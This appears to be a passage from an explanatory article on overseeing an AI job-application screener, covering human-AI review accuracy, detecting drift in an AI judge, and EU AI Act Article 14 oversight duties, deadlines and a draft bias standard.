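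To see how this can happen, suppose the judge is right about 80% of summaries and the recruiter about 70%, and their mistakes are independent. Out of every 100 summaries, on average, both are right on 56 and both are wrong on 6, so they disagree on 38. The judge is right on 24 of those and the recruiter on 14. For the pair to beat the judge alone, the recruiter has to settle more than 63% of the disagreements correctly. Settling them by coin flip would give an overall accuracy of 75%, which is better than the recruiter alone but worse than the judge.

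The meta-analysis found that people and AI working together tended to outperform the better of the two alone when the people were better than the AI, and to do worse when the AI was better. A plausible reason is that experts who are better than the AI can match that baseline by mostly trusting themselves, and improve on it whenever they recognize a good point from the AI. Combinations also did better on creating content than on making decisions. Rating is a decision, so AI assistance is less likely to help reviewers.

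Two experiments from 2026 add only a little evidence. In the parole study by Daish and colleagues, AI advice left people's accuracy almost unchanged, but the advice was no more accurate than a coin flip, so they had nothing to gain from it. The study of Greek teachers can't show whether AI help beats working alone, because every teacher saw a recommended mark.

The safest way to use AI help is therefore to give people the cases they judge better than the machine, and to have them record a verdict before they see the machine's. The company can find those cases by comparing recruiters and the AI judge on summaries with known errors. If the AI judge is better at checking dates and recruiters are better at spotting misleading descriptions of a job, each should do that part alone.

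### Watching the system in use

After the company starts using the screener, its weekly score could fall because the summaries have become worse or because the judge has changed, perhaps after its developer updated the model. *Who Drifted* (2026) studies how to tell these causes apart. To imitate a changed judge, the researchers replaced it with a smaller model in one test and told the original model to score more strictly in another.

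The company can guard against this by having the judge rescore a fixed set of old summaries every week. If their scores move by more than the usual noise between runs, the judge must have changed. If only the new summaries score lower, the cause is the screener or the applications it receives, and recruiters need to read some of the new summaries to find out which.

### What EU law will require

The EU's AI Act requires some human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that filters job applications. Under the European Commission's *Article 14* text, as amended to July 2026, a provider must design such a system so that people can effectively oversee it while in use. The provider can build safeguards into the system, specify measures for the organization that uses it, or both.

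The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to override or ignore its output, and to stop the system. Article 14 also requires that they be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this for police, border, migration and asylum uses where it considers the check disproportionate. Separate checks matter because a second reviewer who defers to the first catches no additional false matches. If each reviewer independently misses 20% of false matches, both will miss only 4%.

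Awareness of automation bias doesn't guarantee that a reviewer will catch errors, and Article 14 sets no minimum for how many they must catch. New York City's audit rule, by contrast, specifies a calculation but little about oversight. A company could go further than Article 14 by occasionally adding summaries with known errors to its recruiters' queue and counting how many of those errors the recruiters catch. It could also test whether they understand what the screener's scores mean.

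These duties don't apply yet. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which covers hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* set these dates in July 2026, after delays in preparing the technical standards had made compliance harder than expected.

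A screener on the market before 2 December 2027 falls under the high-risk rules only if its design changes significantly on or after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes. A private employer could therefore use an old screener for years without the Article 14 duties applying, although replacing its underlying model might well count as a significant change.

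The same regulation makes fairness audits easier. Companies often lack data on race or health because privacy law restricts it. The AI Act already let providers of high-risk systems process such data to detect and correct bias, in exceptional cases and under strict safeguards. The European Union has now extended this permission to organizations that use high-risk systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems. The extended permission applies before the high-risk duties do, so that companies can prepare.

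A draft European standard, prEN 18283, would add detail on bias. CEN-CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act* explains that the Commission requested it to support the Act's rules on data and data governance, so it would complement Article 14 but not spell out how to oversee a system. A working draft circulated in March 2026, and European trade unions proposed more guidance on reducing bias. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the entry for the standard from the German standards body DIN, lists a public draft for November 2026. Companies won't have to follow the final version, but if the EU formally recognizes it, systems that comply with it will be presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers.

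According to DIN, the draft defines concepts, measures and requirements for assessing and treating bias, both in the data used to build or test a system and from the design of the algorithm. This would push evaluators to look beyond outcomes, since a gap in selection rates doesn't show whether the data or the design caused it.

The draft's scope includes bias that is "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer" according to their own specification. This leaves much of the decision about what counts as unfair to the companies that build and use the system, and gives applicants no obvious part in it. *Standardised bias?* describes a related problem for standards bodies. They arguably lack the legitimacy to settle contested questions of fairness on their own, but they may never finish if they wait for companies, unions and civil society to agree.
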